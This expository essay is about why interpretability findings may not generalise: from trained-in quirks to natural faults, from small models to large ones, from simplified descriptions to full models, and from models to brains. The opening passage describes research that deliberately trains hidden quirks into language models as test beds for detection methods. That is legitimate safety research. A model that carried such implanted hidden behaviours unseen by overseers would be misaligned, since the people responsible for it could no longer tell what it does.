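AI safety researchers borrowed the term "model organism" for language models that they train to have a known fault or quirk, so they can test whether an interpretability method finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters how the quirk is trained in. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

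The methods for finding quirks gave very different results on models that behaved alike. An activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also trained 96 models to imitate the outputs of models with quirks. The oracle succeeded only 16.3 per cent of the time on the imitators that learned from the trained models. The ranking of training methods by how easy their quirks were to find rarely held for another quirk or base model.

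Medical researchers face this difficulty with diseases they create in the laboratory. By poisoning a mouse's dopamine neurons, they can give it symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease within days, whereas the human disease develops over years. A treatment that protects the mouse from the poison might do nothing for a patient. Similarly, a method that finds a quirk trained into a model may be detecting traces of hurried retraining that a naturally acquired fault would lack.

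Results from unaltered small models can also mislead. In GPT-2 Small, certain heads lower the scores of all the names in a sentence, perhaps to make the model's prediction less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that the corresponding head lowers only the wrong name and contributes more to the right answer than any other head. This is a single case. Interpretability has no counterpart to the 5 per cent figure. To produce one, someone would have to follow a large set of findings from small models to large ones.

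### Summaries that fail on new data

Results may also fail to carry over from a simplified description to the model it describes. Researchers often keep only the few directions in which activity varies most and study those. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such results carry over by running the simplified versions as models themselves.

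Researchers trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, as in ([]{}). An attention head in these models finds the matching bracket by comparing lists of numbers. When the researchers reduced these lists to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On patterns absent from training, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail on those patterns.

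Another simplification, which made the head attend only to its top choice, erred in the opposite direction. The altered model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. In larger models trained on Java code, simplifying one head left 75 per cent of predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java did not cause a similar gap, so testing on new data doesn't always reveal a problem.

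A direction along which activity varies little can still matter. Suppose one feature adds 10 or −10 to the activity and an independent one adds 1 or −1. The first accounts for just over 99 per cent of the variance, so a summary that keeps 99 per cent can lose the second. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network. The network identified an easy feature perfectly with only two directions kept, but it could only guess at a hard one until the researchers kept at least four.

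Friedman and colleagues point to a parallel in research on the retina. Experimenters long used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so testing with more bars and grids would not have revealed what they do.

### Where brains and models part ways

Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model can only be used to form hypotheses about anything outside the model, because the model may use different computations from the system that produced its training data. Brains and language models differ in several ways that make particular inferences unsafe.

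Brains, unlike transformers, use chemical signals that a wiring diagram leaves out, as the experiments on worms showed. Dopamine, serotonin and many other substances change how strongly whole groups of neurons respond to their inputs. One small circuit in a crab's stomach can produce different rhythms depending on which chemicals reach it. So a neuroscientist who predicts an animal's behaviour from its wiring alone can be wrong even if the diagram is perfect. A steering vector is a poor substitute for a serotonin drug, since it adds fixed numbers to a model's activations and doesn't directly change how each neuron responds to its other inputs.

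If information appears in layer 10 of a transformer, the first ten layers must have produced it from the text so far, because later layers can't affect layer 10 until the model has written a token and read it back. In the brain, feedback is continuous, and later visual areas send many connections back to earlier ones. A signal in an early area a tenth of a second after a picture appears may already reflect the influence of later areas, so finding information there doesn't show that the early area computed it.

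Brains also keep learning while researchers study them. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues followed neurons in mice for weeks and found that many changed their responses, even though the mice performed a task as well as before. A neuroscientist therefore can't assume that a cell will have the same tuning next month, whereas a description of a model's neuron stays correct as long as the model's parameters don't change.

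Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, which probably helps explain why neurons with related jobs often sit close together. Brain scans and electrical stimulation rely on this clustering, because scans average over many neighbouring cells and stimulation affects many at once. In a standard transformer, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so averaging neighbouring heads would mostly mix unrelated signals. Because the order is arbitrary, the lack of such clusters in a model is not evidence that the brain could function without them.

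Researchers know that a language model's first stage of training rewarded predicting the next token, so they can explain a head that attends to the previous token by how it helps with that task. Nobody knows of a single objective for the brain, and Mineault and colleagues list inferring one as a research project. If a network trained to predict words resembles the brain's language areas, that doesn't show that evolution or childhood trained those areas to predict words.

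The last difference affects what a model's statements about itself can prove. People learn the word "pain" partly through their own pain, which is one reason doctors take a patient's report as evidence. A language model learns the word from what people have written, so it could describe pain convincingly whether or not it has any corresponding state. The arrangement of emotion concepts inside a model may likewise reflect how people write about emotions, so it can't by itself show how brains organize them.

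Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that when a model produces human-like text, people are tempted to assume that it also processes information as humans do. One of their examples is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. A person might add 8 and 7 and subtract 12, but a small transformer trained on such sums learned to do them with waves and trigonometry, a method that researchers recognized only after examining the network's internals.
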